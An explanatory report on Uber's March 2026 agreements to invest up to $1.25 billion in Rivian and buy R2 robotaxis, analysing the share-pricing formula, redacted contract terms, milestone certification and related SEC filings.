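# Uber's 2026 investment in Rivian: payments, milestones and robotaxi purchases

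## Uber, Rivian and the contracts they signed

On 18 March 2026 Uber, the ride-hailing company, and Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, signed three contracts. Under these contracts, Uber may invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian by 2031 and buy thousands of self-driving cars for rides ordered through its app. The companies announced the deal the next day. Rivian has not finished the self-driving technology, and it blacked out many of the conditions in the public copies of the contracts, so it takes some work to tell which parts of the announcement are binding.

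Uber began in 2010 and arranges rides, restaurant orders and other deliveries. Rivian has its head office in Irvine, California, and a factory in Normal, Illinois. It sells an SUV and a pickup, both called R1, and a delivery van. In mid-2026 it added the R2, a compact SUV that competes with Tesla's Model Y. The R2 outsold the rest of the range in the third quarter of 2026, its first full quarter, and versions priced from $45,000 should follow in 2027 (Sriram and Roy, 2026, *Rivian says it's on track for $250 million Uber funding by year-end*, Reuters).

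The robotaxi in this deal is an R2 with extra equipment and a driving system that Rivian is still developing. The first R2s would be unsuitable because, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Rivian strike $1.25bn robotaxi deal*, they lack the sensors and chips that Rivian intends to use in the robotaxi and planned to start installing in late 2026.

Unlike an ordinary modern car, a robotaxi can drive without a person supervising it. Many cars on sale can steer, brake and keep their lane, but the driver has to watch them constantly and take over when they make mistakes. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and classes this kind of driver assistance as Level 2. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without human monitoring, but only within set conditions, such as inside one part of a city. A Level 5 vehicle would do so without those limits.

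The *Master Framework Agreement* (2026), Rivian's deployment contract with Uber, uses the SAE scale. It defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can perform "the dynamic driving task" (the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and reacting to traffic) without a person controlling or monitoring it. It does not require Rivian to provide Level 5 technology. It defines "Level 4" separately by referring to another definition, perhaps SAE's own, but Rivian redacted the words that would identify it. The contract also allows employees to sit in the car or watch it remotely while it moves, so a Rivian on Uber's app could be capable of Level 4 and still have an employee on board.

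### Why Uber wants cars and Rivian wants a fleet customer

Uber once tried to build self-driving cars itself through a unit called the Advanced Technologies Group. The unit ran up heavy losses, and in 2018 one of its test vehicles struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first death involving a self-driving car. The state's governor suspended Uber's testing, Uber closed the Arizona programme, and in 2020 it sold the unit for shares in Aurora Innovation, a self-driving truck company. *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again* (Mathews, 2026) recounts this history and describes how Uber then put other companies' robotaxis on its app, including Waymo's in Austin and Motional's in Las Vegas. The partner owns and operates the vehicles and Uber supplies the riders, so Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, could keep describing the company as a marketplace that owns no cars.

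That changed in 2025, when Uber agreed to buy and deploy up to 20,000 vehicles made by Lucid and equipped with a driving system from the start-up Nuro. The Rivian deal follows the same pattern. Uber still builds neither the cars nor the software, but as Mathews points out, owning cars brings risks that running a marketplace does not: the cars lose value, they may stand idle, and the owner has greater liability if one causes harm.

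In public, Khosrowshahi has mostly explained why Uber chose Rivian. In the joint press release of 19 March, he praises the company for designing the vehicle, its computer and its software together and for manufacturing at scale in the United States. Uber's reason for owning cars at all has to be inferred. A partner that owns its robotaxis can move them to another app or start its own. Uber negotiated for Rivian's robotaxis to run exclusively on its platform, which suggests that it wants a supply that nobody can withdraw.

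Rivian's motives are easier to find because they are in its accounts. *电动汽车Rivian第三季营收22亿美元* (雷, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the results, reports that Rivian lost $907 million on revenue of $2.155 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $3.05 billion over the first nine months. Sriram and Roy add that Rivian still loses money on each car, although it cut the cost per vehicle by more than $12,000 in one quarter, and that it relies on a joint venture with Volkswagen for much of its revenue.

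Uber's investment is modest compared with those figures. At the rate Rivian used cash in 2026, the first $300 million would last about four weeks and the full $1.25 billion less than four months. Rivian also held $5.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In its first-quarter results, Rivian (2026) reported that it had already taken $1 billion from Volkswagen on the condition that its technology passed a round of winter testing.

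Uber brings Rivian a customer and money for one particular purpose. Under Rivian's *Subscription Agreement* (2026), the contract for the shares, Rivian must spend the proceeds on developing Level 4 software and hardware and fitting them into its vehicles. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice of an important event that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Rivian dropped its expectation of positive adjusted EBITDA in 2027. (EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.) Rivian attributed the change to higher research spending on autonomy.

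Uber's orders may matter more to Rivian than its investment. Rivian expects to deliver 65,000 to 70,000 vehicles in 2026, so an order for 10,000 robotaxis equals about a seventh of a year's output, though Rivian would presumably build them over several years. Uber would pay licence fees for the driving software on top of the price of each car. Mathews thinks Rivian is using Uber's orders and cash to help finance its move into autonomous driving, and the accounts support this interpretation.

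### From October 2025 to the announcement

The earliest trace of the deal is a mutual non-disclosure agreement between Uber and Rivian's operating subsidiary, dated 8 October 2025, which the parties carried over into the subscription agreement. A month later, Rivian (2025) announced with its third-quarter results that it would hold an "Autonomy & AI Day" on 11 December. There it presented the third-generation autonomy platform that the robotaxi will use. The companies could therefore share confidential information two months before the public saw the technology, but the agreement's date alone doesn't show what they discussed in that time or whether they were considering an investment from the start.

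They signed on 18 March 2026. On 19 March they issued the press release, and Rivian filed the Form 8-K with the contracts attached. The announced terms were these:

| Term | What the companies announced | Qualification in the press release |
|---|---|---|
| First investment | $300 million | Regulatory approval |
| Total investment | Up to $1.25 billion through 2031 | Autonomy milestones, each by a specific date |
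| First vehicles | 10,000 R2 robotaxis | Uber "or its fleet partners" are "expected" to buy them |
| Further vehicles | Up to 40,000 more, from 2030 | An option |
| Cities | San Francisco and Miami in 2028, 25 cities by the end of 2031 | The 25 cities assume that Rivian achieves every milestone |

In the summary at the top of the release, Uber and Rivian describe that option as one "to purchase" up to 40,000 more vehicles, but four paragraphs down they call it an option "to negotiate the purchase". An option to purchase lets a buyer require the sale, while an option to negotiate only entitles it to talks.

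Some press coverage described the purchases more firmly than the companies did. Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026) says Uber or its fleet partners "will buy" the 10,000 vehicles, while the companies said only that they expected this.

### Three contracts and a holding company

The three contracts total 95 pages, based on the page counts in BamSEC's *Material Contracts*, a listing of company filings. Each covers a different subject and has a slightly different set of parties.

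The subscription agreement deals with the money. In it Rivian's listed parent company, Rivian Automotive, Inc., agrees to sell shares in five tranches, one for each of five milestones, at prices that follow the market. The buyer is SMB Holding Corporation, a Delaware company. Its address for notices is 1725 3rd Street, San Francisco, which is also Uber's principal place of business, and Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Uber on the partnership, receives copies of the notices. Uber itself signed only for the definitions and the general provisions. One of those provisions does a lot of work, though: Uber must make SMB pay, and must supply it with the funds to do so. Rivian therefore need not worry about whether SMB has any assets of its own. (Anyone who opens the agreement will find Uber under the name "United" throughout, probably a code name left over from the negotiations.)

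The master framework agreement covers the whole partnership and lasts ten years, with one-year renewals if both sides agree. Uber signed it with a subsidiary, Rivian, LLC, and the parent company joined for only two sections. It contains the exclusivity terms and Uber's promise to buy vehicles. For each market, Rivian and Uber must still negotiate a separate "deployment plan", which should settle who owns the cars, what Rivian earns from them, how well they must perform and which safety standards apply. At signing, the two sides promised only to negotiate these plans in good faith.

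In the Form 8-K, Rivian summarises the vehicle production agreement between Uber and the same subsidiary. Under it, Rivian designs and builds the robotaxi to agreed specifications and gives a warranty, and Uber sends forecasts of how many it wants, where and when. The contracts for the sale of vehicles, and for parts and repairs afterwards, are separate. Rivian attached neither to the Form 8-K, and in the framework agreement the parties wrote that they "will enter into" them, so they had probably not signed them in March.

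If the framework agreement ends, the production agreement ends too. Either Rivian or SMB may then also terminate the subscription agreement, which would cancel any tranche of the share purchase that SMB has not yet paid.

The press release carries less legal weight than the contracts and Rivian's summary of them. Rivian filed the contracts and the summary but only "furnished" the release, so the release falls outside Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents. The general rules against fraud still apply to it. Rivian also made its summary subject to the full text of the contracts. A contract therefore governs wherever it differs from the press release.

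### What the black marks hide

Much of the contracts' text is not public. SEC rules require a listed company to publish its important contracts, but Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K lets the company redact passages that it treats as confidential and that are not material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would not need them to make a decision. There are legitimate reasons to redact. Another robotaxi buyer who knew Uber's price would bargain harder with Rivian, and another carmaker could use it to offer Uber a lower one. Item 601(a)(5) also lets a company leave out whole schedules and exhibits, and Rivian has agreed to give the SEC copies on request.

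Rivian used the first rule to replace many terms with three asterisks in square brackets, including the size of every tranche after the first, the length of the exclusivity period, most of the definition of an Uber competitor and all seven exceptions to Uber's promise to buy vehicles. It is hard to see how all of this could be immaterial when Sriram and Roy describe the Uber funding as crucial to Rivian's effort to narrow its losses. Rivian's best answer is probably that investors know the four later tranches total $950 million and don't need the split. That answer is weaker for the seven exceptions, because nobody outside the companies can tell how much Uber's promise is worth without reading them.

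A redacted contract still reveals a fair amount. The numbering and defined terms remain, so a reader can count seven exceptions without being able to read any of them. The framework agreement lists four consequences of a "Phase 2 Nullification Event", all redacted, but a neighbouring clause makes it fairly clear that the event occurs if the two sides fail to agree in time on a price for the later 40,000 vehicles. Some numbers also remain, including the 10,000 and the 40,000. The size of a redaction is a poor guide to how much is missing, because the same three asterisks replace a single figure in one clause and an entire subsection in another.

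Rivian removed the dollar amounts of the later tranches in March, but they were partly public by October. Sriram and Roy reported that Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, was "very confident" of reaching a milestone before the end of 2026 that would release $250 million. He declined to tell them what the milestone required.

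## The first $300 million and how the shares are priced

By early December 2026, Uber was known to have paid only the first $300 million of the $1.25 billion. When the companies announced the deal, Fortune (2026) described this money as committed, "subject to regulatory approval". The contract also sets several other conditions and the formula for how many shares Uber gets.

### What could still have stopped the payment

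Rivian did not have to show that its driving system worked to receive the first tranche. Before each of the four later payments, Rivian has to certify that it has reached a milestone, and SMB, the company through which Uber invests, has to be satisfied that it has. The subscription agreement exempts the first payment, which is tied to Milestone 1, from this procedure. SMB pays and Rivian issues the shares five business days after antitrust clearance is obtained and the other closing conditions are met. The Form 8-K mentions "proven autonomy quality" only in connection with later milestones. Uber therefore seems to have owed the $300 million whether or not the technology made any progress.

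The largest exception to the commitment concerned antitrust clearance. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to many large share purchases to notify the American antitrust authorities and wait before completing them. Rivian and SMB agreed to try to file within 20 business days of signing, which meant by mid-April, and to split the filing fees. If they disagreed about how to handle the regulators, SMB would decide. But neither had to accept a regulator's demand for concessions, such as selling a business or restricting how it operates, so either could have let the investment fail over such a demand without breaching the contract. The risk was probably small because the stake was less than 2%.

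The closing also required that no court or government order stand against the deal and that Nasdaq, where Rivian's shares trade, not object to the new shares.

SMB could refuse to pay if Rivian was in "Continuing Breach" of its basic warranties, which are statements about itself that Rivian must be able to repeat on the day of closing. They cover, among other things, its accounts and SEC filings, its compliance with the law, its solvency, and the absence of any lawsuit likely to do the company serious harm. Because the breach had to be continuing, SMB still had to pay if Rivian broke a Nasdaq rule in April but complied again by the closing. Lawsuits brought by Uber don't count, so Uber could not sue Rivian and then use the case as a reason not to pay. A second group of warranties, on permits, intellectual property, insurance and taxes, only had to be true at signing, or Rivian had to have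 fixed the problem since.

Buyers often reserve the right to withdraw if the other company's business deteriorates badly before closing, but Uber did not. Rivian warranted at signing that nothing since the end of 2025 had caused such a deterioration. However, that warranty is in neither group that SMB could rely on at the closing. A poor launch of the R2 or a fall in the share price would therefore not have released Uber unless Rivian became insolvent.

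Uber would also have found it hard not to pay. The contract lets either side seek specific performance, an order to carry out the deal rather than just compensate the other side for breaking it. SMB may not deduct money that Rivian owes under other agreements between them. But disputes go to confidential arbitration in San Francisco, so a dispute over payment could continue for some time before shareholders heard of it.

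The money was committed in the sense that Uber had given up nearly all of its discretion over paying it. Whether the payment went ahead depended mostly on regulators, the courts, Nasdaq and Rivian itself.

### The closing in the second quarter

The first tranche closed between 30 April and 30 June 2026. In its first-quarter results on 30 April, Rivian still expected to receive the $300 million during the second quarter. Uber's filings show that it had acquired the shares by the end of June.

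These filings are on Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investors list the American shares they hold, and several websites republish the contents. Arkolith's *Uber Technologies, Inc* lists seven holdings at the end of March, none of them in Rivian. Equibles' *Uber Technologies, Inc* shows the next filing, which includes a new position of 19,553,911 Rivian shares worth $339,260,355. SentiSense's *Uber Technologies* gives the same share count for 30 June. A 13F reports only what an investor holds on the last day of the quarter, so it can't narrow the date any further.

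Rivian's cash balance also suggests that Uber's first $300 million arrived in the second quarter. According to Electrek (2026), Rivian's cash and short-term investments rose from $4.83 billion to $5.31 billion during the quarter, even though its free cash flow was minus $849 million. About $1.33 billion must have come from other sources, and Volkswagen's $1 billion and Uber's $300 million account for nearly all of it. By the end of July, the only Uber payment that Rivian still listed as expected in 2026 was the next one, of $250 million.

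### How the price is set

The contract fixes the cash for each tranche and lets the number of shares vary:

Shares issued = cash ÷ 30-day average price

The 30-day average price is the simple mean of the daily volume-weighted average prices that Bloomberg calculates for 30 consecutive trading days. Each daily figure is the total value of Rivian shares traded in the regular session divided by the number of shares traded. Larger trades therefore have more effect on a day's average, but each day counts equally in the final price, regardless of how many shares were traded.

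For the first tranche, the 30 trading days ran from 3 February to 17 March 2026, the day before signing. For each later tranche, they end on the last trading day before Rivian reaches the milestone. Any fraction of a share is rounded up, and SMB pays the difference.

Dividing $300 million by 19,553,911 shares gives about $15.34 a share. The contract prices shares to a hundredth of a cent, which allows a stricter check. At $15.3422 a share, the formula gives 19,553,910.13 shares, which rounds up to 19,553,911. Only about one share count in 127 would fit a price with four decimal places, so the match is good evidence that Uber's holding at the end of June consisted only of the first tranche. The rounding also implies that SMB paid about $13 more than $300 million.

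Uber's price didn't reflect the market's reaction to the deal. Fortune reported that Rivian's shares rose 10% in early trading on the morning of the announcement, but the 30-day pricing period had already ended. The later tranches work the same way, so a jump in the share price after Rivian announces a milestone won't reduce the number of shares Uber receives for that tranche.

The price was fixed at least six weeks before the closing, and Uber bore any gain or loss from then on. The value in the 13F works out at $17.35 a share on 30 June, a paper gain of about $39 million, but by mid-August the holding was worth less than Uber had paid. Benzinga's *Institutional Investors Added Over 70 Million RIVN Shares* (2026) says that Uber opened the position "at just over $289 million", but that is the number of shares multiplied by the August price, not what Uber paid. At $13.54, the price 雷 gives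 for November, the shares were worth about $265 million, 12% less than they cost.

### How large a stake Uber gets

Rivian had 1,256,505,294 Class A shares on 21 April, according to Volkswagen's *Schedule 13G/A* (2026), a report on its stake in Rivian. The first tranche was 1.6% of that total. Rivian has since issued more shares to Volkswagen and to the public, which diluted Uber's stake. The market value and share price that 雷 reports for November imply about 1.46 billion shares in all, which would put Uber's stake at about 1.3%.

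The number of shares the other $950 million will buy is not yet known, because it depends on share prices in the weeks before each milestone. The table shows the result if all four tranches were priced at the same average. It starts from 1.46 billion shares and assumes Rivian issues no others and Uber sells none.

| 30-day average price | Shares for $950 million | Uber's total, with the first tranche | Uber's stake |
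|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 95.0 million | 114.6 million | 7.4% |
| $13.54 (November 2026) | 70.2 million | 89.7 million | 5.9% |
| $15.34 (first tranche) | 61.9 million | 81.5 million | 5.4% |
| $30.00 | 31.7 million | 51.2 million | 3.4% |

In practice each tranche will have its own price, and the cheaper tranches will count for more in the average price per share. If SMB paid half of the $950 million at $10 a share and half at $30, it would receive 63.3 million shares at an average of $15 each, rather than the $20 midpoint, because the half spent at $10 would buy three times as many shares as the half spent at $30.

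Rivian's existing shareholders benefit from a high share price before a milestone, because Rivian then gives up less of the company for the same cash. The new shares would increase the total number of shares by 6.5% at $10 and by 2.2% at $30. The price matters less to Uber, because SMB gets shares worth roughly what it pays whatever the average is. If the price is low, SMB gets a larger percentage of the company, but the market values the company less.

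This arrangement is less favorable to Uber than a right to buy all $1.25 billion of shares at a price fixed at signing, $15.34, would have been. With that right, Uber would have profited on the whole sum if its orders, or progress on self-driving, had pushed Rivian's shares to $30. Under the actual terms, only the first $300 million benefits from price rises since March 2026. If the price doubles before a later milestone, Uber gets half as many shares for the same cash. If the price falls, Uber gets more shares. The November price was below $15.34, so on that date the formula was better for Uber than an obligation to pay the March price would have been.

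Because the share price is averaged over 30 days, SMB can receive shares worth more or less than it pays. Suppose Rivian's shares climbed steadily from $14 to $18 over the 30 days before the milestone that releases $250 million. The average would be $16, so SMB would receive 15.6 million shares, worth $281 million at $18 each. If the shares fell steadily from $18 to $14 instead, SMB would receive the same number, but they would be worth $219 million. The milestone's date determines which 30 days count, so both companies have a financial reason to care exactly when it is.

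A long average still protects both of them. A single day's price can swing on a rumour and is easier to manipulate. Averaging over thirty days of trading reduces both effects, but the average may be out of date by the time SMB pays.

### Warrants in place of shares

SMB had to take shares in the first tranche, but from the second tranche on it may choose pre-funded warrants instead. The holder of a pre-funded warrant pays almost the whole share price in advance and can receive the share later for $0.001. SMB must tell Rivian which it has chosen at least five business days before the closing.

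The warrants cost SMB the same as shares. If it took $250 million worth at $15.34, it would get rights to about 16.3 million shares and have roughly $16,300 left to pay. Instead of paying that in cash, SMB could use a "cashless" exercise, giving up about one in 15,000 of the shares to cover the exercise price. SMB can exercise the warrants as soon as it receives them, and they never expire.

Since the money is the same either way, Uber must want warrants for reasons of control or regulation. A warrant carries no vote until the holder exercises it, and antitrust filings generally depend on how many voting shares a buyer holds. Taking warrants would let Uber pay Rivian on time and put off a new filing. Another term in the contract also addresses antitrust filings. Rivian can sometimes delay a resale of Uber's shares, but not in the 60 days after it certifies a milestone if the new tranche would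 otherwise require SMB to make an antitrust filing. Uber could then sell some of its older shares to stay below the threshold.

Rivian's other shareholders should count the warrants as shares from the start, because Uber has paid for them and will presumably exercise them. Warrants may be harder to see than shares, though. Equibles says its list leaves them out, so an unchanged number of Rivian shares on that list would not prove that Uber had skipped a payment.

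### The 19.99% limit and shareholder votes

SMB may not exercise a warrant if this would take its holding above a set limit, which can be no higher than 19.99% of Rivian's shares. The limit stays below 20% because of two Nasdaq rules. Rule 5635(b) requires shareholder approval before a company issues shares that would cause a change of control, which Nasdaq generally starts to look for at 20%. Rule 5635(d) requires a shareholder vote before a private sale of 20% or more of the company at less than a minimum price, which Nasdaq bases on the market price just before signing. The later tranches could well be priced below that minimum, because their prices fall if the market price does.

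If these rules require a shareholder vote, the subscription agreement makes approval a condition of closing, and Rivian must make commercially reasonable efforts to hold a special meeting. If shareholders voted no, SMB would not have to buy the shares that needed approval.

Rivian's share price would have to fall a long way before Uber's shares alone required such a vote. Twenty percent of the April share count is about 251 million shares. Uber's whole investment would reach that number only if the last $950 million were priced at an average of about $4.10 a share, less than a third of the November price. Reaching the 19.99% limit on the larger November count would require an average below $2.80, unless Uber also bought Rivian shares on the open market. At such prices Rivian might also struggle to repeat its warranty that it is solvent, so the conditions are most likely to hold up the money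 when Rivian needs it most.

### Uber's right to sell

Rivian sold the shares privately, without registering them with the SEC, so at first SMB cannot freely resell them to the public. But at any time after a closing, SMB can require Rivian to register its shares for resale, and Rivian must file the paperwork within 20 days. SMB may also ask for an underwritten offering, in which banks sell the shares to investors, if the shares on offer are worth at least $100 million. In November, the first tranche alone was worth well over that.

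Rivian's board may delay a sale by postponing its registration for up to 60 days, once a year, if filing then would seriously harm the company. Rivian can also make SMB wait while Rivian carries out its own offering. Rivian pays most of the registration costs, including up to $50,000 for SMB's lawyers, and SMB pays the banks' commissions.

For each tranche, this right matters mainly in the first six months. After that, SEC Rule 144 generally allows an investor with no control over the company to sell such shares without registration or volume limits, as long as the company keeps its public reports current. Uber owns 1.3% of Rivian, so it probably counts as such an investor. Six months from the closing falls between the end of October and the end of December 2026, so Uber can either sell the first tranche freely already or will be able to soon.

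SMB declared in the contract that it was buying the shares as an investment, not to resell them. That states its intention at the time but does not oblige it to keep them. The public text has no minimum holding period, although Rivian redacted all of Section 7.17, including its title, and that section could contain a restriction on sales. Uber does sell shares in its partners. Between March and June 2026, its holding in Aurora, the company that took over its self-driving unit, fell from 326 million shares to 258 million, according to figures from Arkolith and Equibles. Over the same period, its stake in Lucid nearly tripled. Uber's shares in Rivian are therefore weak evidence of how long it intends to stay, and its vehicle orders should be a better guide.

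### What Rivian may spend the money on

Rivian must spend every tranche of Uber's money on Level 4 development, and this duty continues even if the subscription agreement ends. But the restriction is loose. The clause covers putting Level 4 technology into "company vehicles, including for robotaxi applications", so Rivian may also spend the money on self-driving technology for the cars it sells to the public. The public text doesn't require a separate account or regular reports to Uber on the spending, and it sets no deadline.

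Rivian's work on the robotaxi would be hard to separate from work on its other cars, because an engineer who improves the driving model is working on both. According to notes on the second-quarter earnings call in Longport's *RIVN (Trans)*, Rivian is training one model for everything from supervised trips to Level 4, and the versions differ only in their sensors and computing power.

Rivian also planned to spend heavily on self-driving regardless of the contract, as it made clear when it gave up its 2027 profit target. It could satisfy the clause by assigning the $300 million to salaries and equipment already in its budget, which would free the same amount of other cash for building the R2. The restriction would start to matter if Rivian wanted to cut spending on its Level 4 programme below the amount it had received from Uber.

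## The milestones that release the other $950 million

The remaining $950 million comes in four tranches, each tied to one of Milestones 2 to 5. Rivian published a definition of each milestone, but the definitions only refer to Exhibit A, an attachment missing from the public copy. The procedure for deciding whether Rivian has reached a milestone is mostly public, and it leaves both companies more room for judgment than the announcement suggested.

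### Reaching a milestone and getting paid

Rivian doesn't automatically get the money when it reaches a milestone, though press coverage often suggests that it does. Rivian decides when it thinks it has reached a milestone, and SMB then decides whether it agrees. SMB pays only after that, and only if several other conditions hold. RivianTrackr's *Rivian’s Robotaxi Deal With Uber Comes With a Lot of Strings Attached*, a commentary on a fan site, also rightly warns that the funding won't flow if the technology progresses too slowly.

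Weeks can pass between these steps. According to Rivian, the winter test that released Volkswagen's $1 billion ended in March 2026, but the money arrived only on 30 April.

The five milestones in the subscription agreement release investment money. Uber's promise to buy vehicles has its own triggers in the framework agreement. Rivian redacted those triggers, so the public text doesn't show whether any of them are the same as the five milestones. Some reports also mix up the investment with the vehicle orders. Fortune, for example, reported that Uber plans to buy 10,000 robotaxis if Rivian meets "development and validation milestones".

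Rivian could earn a tranche by reaching a milestone and still not be ready to launch cars on Uber's app in a particular city, because each market also needs its own deployment plan. Under the framework agreement in Rivian's *Form 8-K* (2026), that plan may include separate vehicle testing.

### From Rivian's notice to Uber's payment

For Milestones 2 to 5, the milestone achievement date is the day on which Rivian "determines" that it has reached the milestone. Rivian must then send SMB a written notice that certifies the achievement and states the date. Rivian redacted the number of days it has to send the notice.

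The achievement date matters because it fixes the 30-day average price, and its definition gives Rivian some leeway. After a test drive, engineers may need three weeks to analyse the recordings before Rivian determines that the car passed. Read literally, the contract makes the day of that determination the achievement date. SMB can challenge this even if it agrees that the car passed, because it has to validate that Rivian achieved the milestone on the stated date.

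SMB has a fixed period, whose length is also redacted, to check Rivian's claim. During that time Rivian must give SMB, or another Uber company, the information and access it reasonably requests, so Uber's own engineers can presumably examine the results. But Rivian may withhold legally privileged material, anything that a law or a confidentiality agreement forbids it to share, and "highly confidential and competitively sensitive or proprietary information".

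That last exception is broad. The best evidence of a self-driving car's performance includes recordings of its mistakes and explanations of what caused them. A carmaker would be reluctant to show these to a company that also works with its competitors, and RivianTrackr counts more than 25 self-driving partnerships at Uber. The contract's antitrust section lets either company restrict sensitive documents to the other's outside lawyers. The clause on milestone data has no similar compromise, and it doesn't provide for an independent laboratory to examine the data on Uber's behalf.

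Rivian would hurt itself by withholding too much, though, because SMB has to be satisfied before it confirms anything. Uber should also know a good deal before the notice arrives, because the framework agreement requires Rivian to tell Uber about major updates to its Level 4 software, hardware and production schedule. The companies also have a steering committee that meets regularly, with two members from each side.

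SMB must send Rivian a confirmation notice once it has reached "reasonable satisfaction" that Rivian achieved the milestone on the stated date. American courts generally treat such wording as an objective standard, which is met if a reasonable investor in SMB's position, with the same evidence, would accept that Rivian had achieved the milestone. Under that standard, SMB couldn't refuse to send the notice just because Uber had lost interest in robotaxis or preferred another supplier.

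How well this protects Rivian depends on how objective the test is. A requirement to deliver a certain number of vehicles would leave little to dispute, but two reasonable engineers could look at the same data and disagree about whether the car drives as well as a careful human.

Uber may also have a financial motive to dispute a milestone. The pricing period ends the day before the achievement date, so SMB knows what it would pay per share while it is still checking the milestone. If Rivian's shares then fell to 20% below the average price, SMB would be about to pay $250 million for shares worth $200 million. If they rose, it would have a reason to confirm the milestone quickly.

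Rivian redacted the end of this clause, which may cover what happens if SMB refuses or fails to answer. In the legible text, SMB's silence doesn't help Rivian, because the payment date depends on SMB's confirmation and, under a general clause, a party doesn't give up a right by delaying its use. Rivian could still argue that SMB had broken the contract by withholding a confirmation it owed. Under ordinary contract law, a party can't avoid a payment by wrongly blocking the step that makes it due.

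To start such a dispute, Rivian would send a written notice stating the amount at issue and the main points of disagreement. The companies would then have 30 days to settle, and either could ask for their chief executives to meet within the first ten. If they didn't settle, the case would go to an arbitrator from JAMS, a private arbitration company whose arbitrators are mostly retired judges and lawyers. The published text doesn't provide for an engineer to decide technical questions. The loser pays the winner's reasonable legal fees, which should discourage weak claims and weak refusals.

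If SMB confirms the milestone, it pays five business days after the confirmation or after the last of the other closing conditions is met, whichever is later. Those conditions are largely the same as for the first $300 million. Rivian also has to certify the milestone again in a document dated the day of the closing.

Rivian could therefore reach a milestone and never receive the money if the framework agreement ended before the closing. SMB could also pay for a milestone that Rivian had narrowly missed, because the companies can waive conditions in writing, so a payment wouldn't prove that the car had met the original standard.

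### Deadlines and extensions

Exhibit A sets a deadline for each milestone, but the companies haven't announced any of the dates. The deadline applies to reaching the milestone, so apparently Rivian could reach it on the last day and SMB could confirm it weeks later.

Rivian and SMB can move a deadline by signing an agreement. The definition then continues with a redacted phrase, which might limit how far they can move the deadline or extend it automatically in some circumstances, such as a delay caused by a regulator. Extensions and waivers must be in writing, and accepting one late milestone wouldn't oblige SMB to accept another.

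The payment clauses and the unredacted termination clauses don't mention the deadlines, so the consequences of missing one are presumably in Exhibit A or a redacted passage, possibly the first ground for ending the subscription agreement, which Rivian redacted entirely. Without that text, an outsider can't tell whether Uber would still owe the tranche for a milestone met late.

Investors might not hear about an extension either. SEC rules require a company to report material changes to its important contracts, but Rivian would first have to judge the new date material. It treated the original dates as immaterial when it left them out of the filing.

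### The missing Exhibit A

The public filing doesn't include Exhibit A to the subscription agreement, even in redacted form. The agreement ends with its signature pages, and the framework agreement follows immediately. Rivian did publish Exhibit B, the form of the pre-funded warrant, as a separate document.

The contents of Exhibit A have to be inferred from references elsewhere. It contains the definitions and deadlines, procedures for achieving the milestones beyond those in the main text, and a definition of "Production-Intent AVs" (autonomous vehicles).

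Rivian may omit an attachment or redact text only if what it withholds isn't material. It has good commercial reasons to keep this attachment secret, because the thresholds would show competitors how good Rivian expects its system to be and when, and traders who knew the dates could trade around the 30-day pricing period.

The case for disclosing the tests is also strong. They partly determine whether Rivian receives a sum equal to about 17% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, and shareholders can't estimate its chances of getting the money without knowing what the tests are.

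### What "proven autonomy quality" might mean

Rivian's only public description of what the milestones require is in its Form 8-K, where it states that certain milestones "require the fulfillment of proven autonomy quality". "Certain" implies that at least one milestone doesn't, so Rivian may be able to earn part of the $950 million by building or delivering vehicles, for example. "Proven" suggests that Rivian needs evidence from tests or from service on the road. "Quality" could refer to safety, the share of trips the car completes without help, or how smoothly it drives.

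The phrase may not be a defined term. The subscription agreement and the framework agreement list their definitions alphabetically, and neither list has a redacted entry where "proven" would go. The vehicle production agreement has a redacted entry between "Personnel" and "Recall", but many other terms would fit there. If a precise definition exists, it is probably in Exhibit A.

Much depends on the details of how a milestone is defined. Suppose, as an invented example, that one required the robotaxi to average at least 10,000 miles between interventions (moments when a person takes over from the driving system). There is no sign that the real contract uses this measure or number.

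The result would depend first on which interventions count. Suppose safety drivers take over 80 times in 200,000 miles, and engineers replay each case in a simulator and conclude that the car would have caused danger in only 12. The car averages 2,500 miles per takeover and fails badly if all 80 count, but it averages about 16,700 miles and passes easily if only those 12 do.

The choice of roads could matter just as much. Suppose the car needs one intervention every 40,000 miles on highways but one every 4,000 miles on city streets. If a tenth of the test miles are in the city, the average is:

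1 ÷ (0.9/40,000 + 0.1/4,000) ≈ 21,000 miles

If half the test is on city streets, the average drops to about 7,300 miles. The same car passes if city streets make up no more than a third of the test. Rivian could also raise the average by testing in dry weather or daylight, unless the contract specified the conditions.

The length of the test determines how much luck is involved. Suppose that the car has to drive 10,000 miles without a single intervention, and that interventions occur at random at a steady rate. The chance of passing is then:

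e^(−10,000 ÷ the car's true average in miles)

A car that needs an intervention every 5,000 miles, twice as often as the standard allows, would pass about 14% of the time, while a car that needs one only every 20,000 miles would fail 39% of the time. If Rivian could try five times, the worse car would have a 52% chance of passing at least once. A test of 200,000 miles with at most 20 interventions would be much fairer, because each car would have less than a one in 500 chance of getting the wrong result.

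Rivian also updates its software regularly, so the contract would need to specify whether miles driven on an older version count. Without these details, an announcement that Rivian had met a milestone for "proven autonomy quality" would give little information about the car.

### Clues to the order of the milestones

Other clauses give some clues about what the milestones are and when they fall, but Exhibit A could contradict any of the inferences below.

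Milestone 1 was probably the signing of the contracts or something equally formal. Rivian didn't have to certify it, and the price formula treats the signing date like the achievement dates of the later milestones.

Rivian expects to reach the next milestone in 2026, when very few of its cars will have the robotaxi's sensors. Lambert (2026) reported that Rivian's employees would get R2s with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, in late 2026 and customers in 2027. The next milestone is therefore unlikely to require a driverless taxi service or a large fleet.

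It may instead involve the "Production-Intent AVs" in Exhibit A. In the car industry, a production-intent vehicle is a prototype built to the design planned for regular production. A requirement to build a few of these or test them on the road would fit the timing and resemble Volkswagen's winter test, which covered what Rivian called a "production-intent" electronic architecture.

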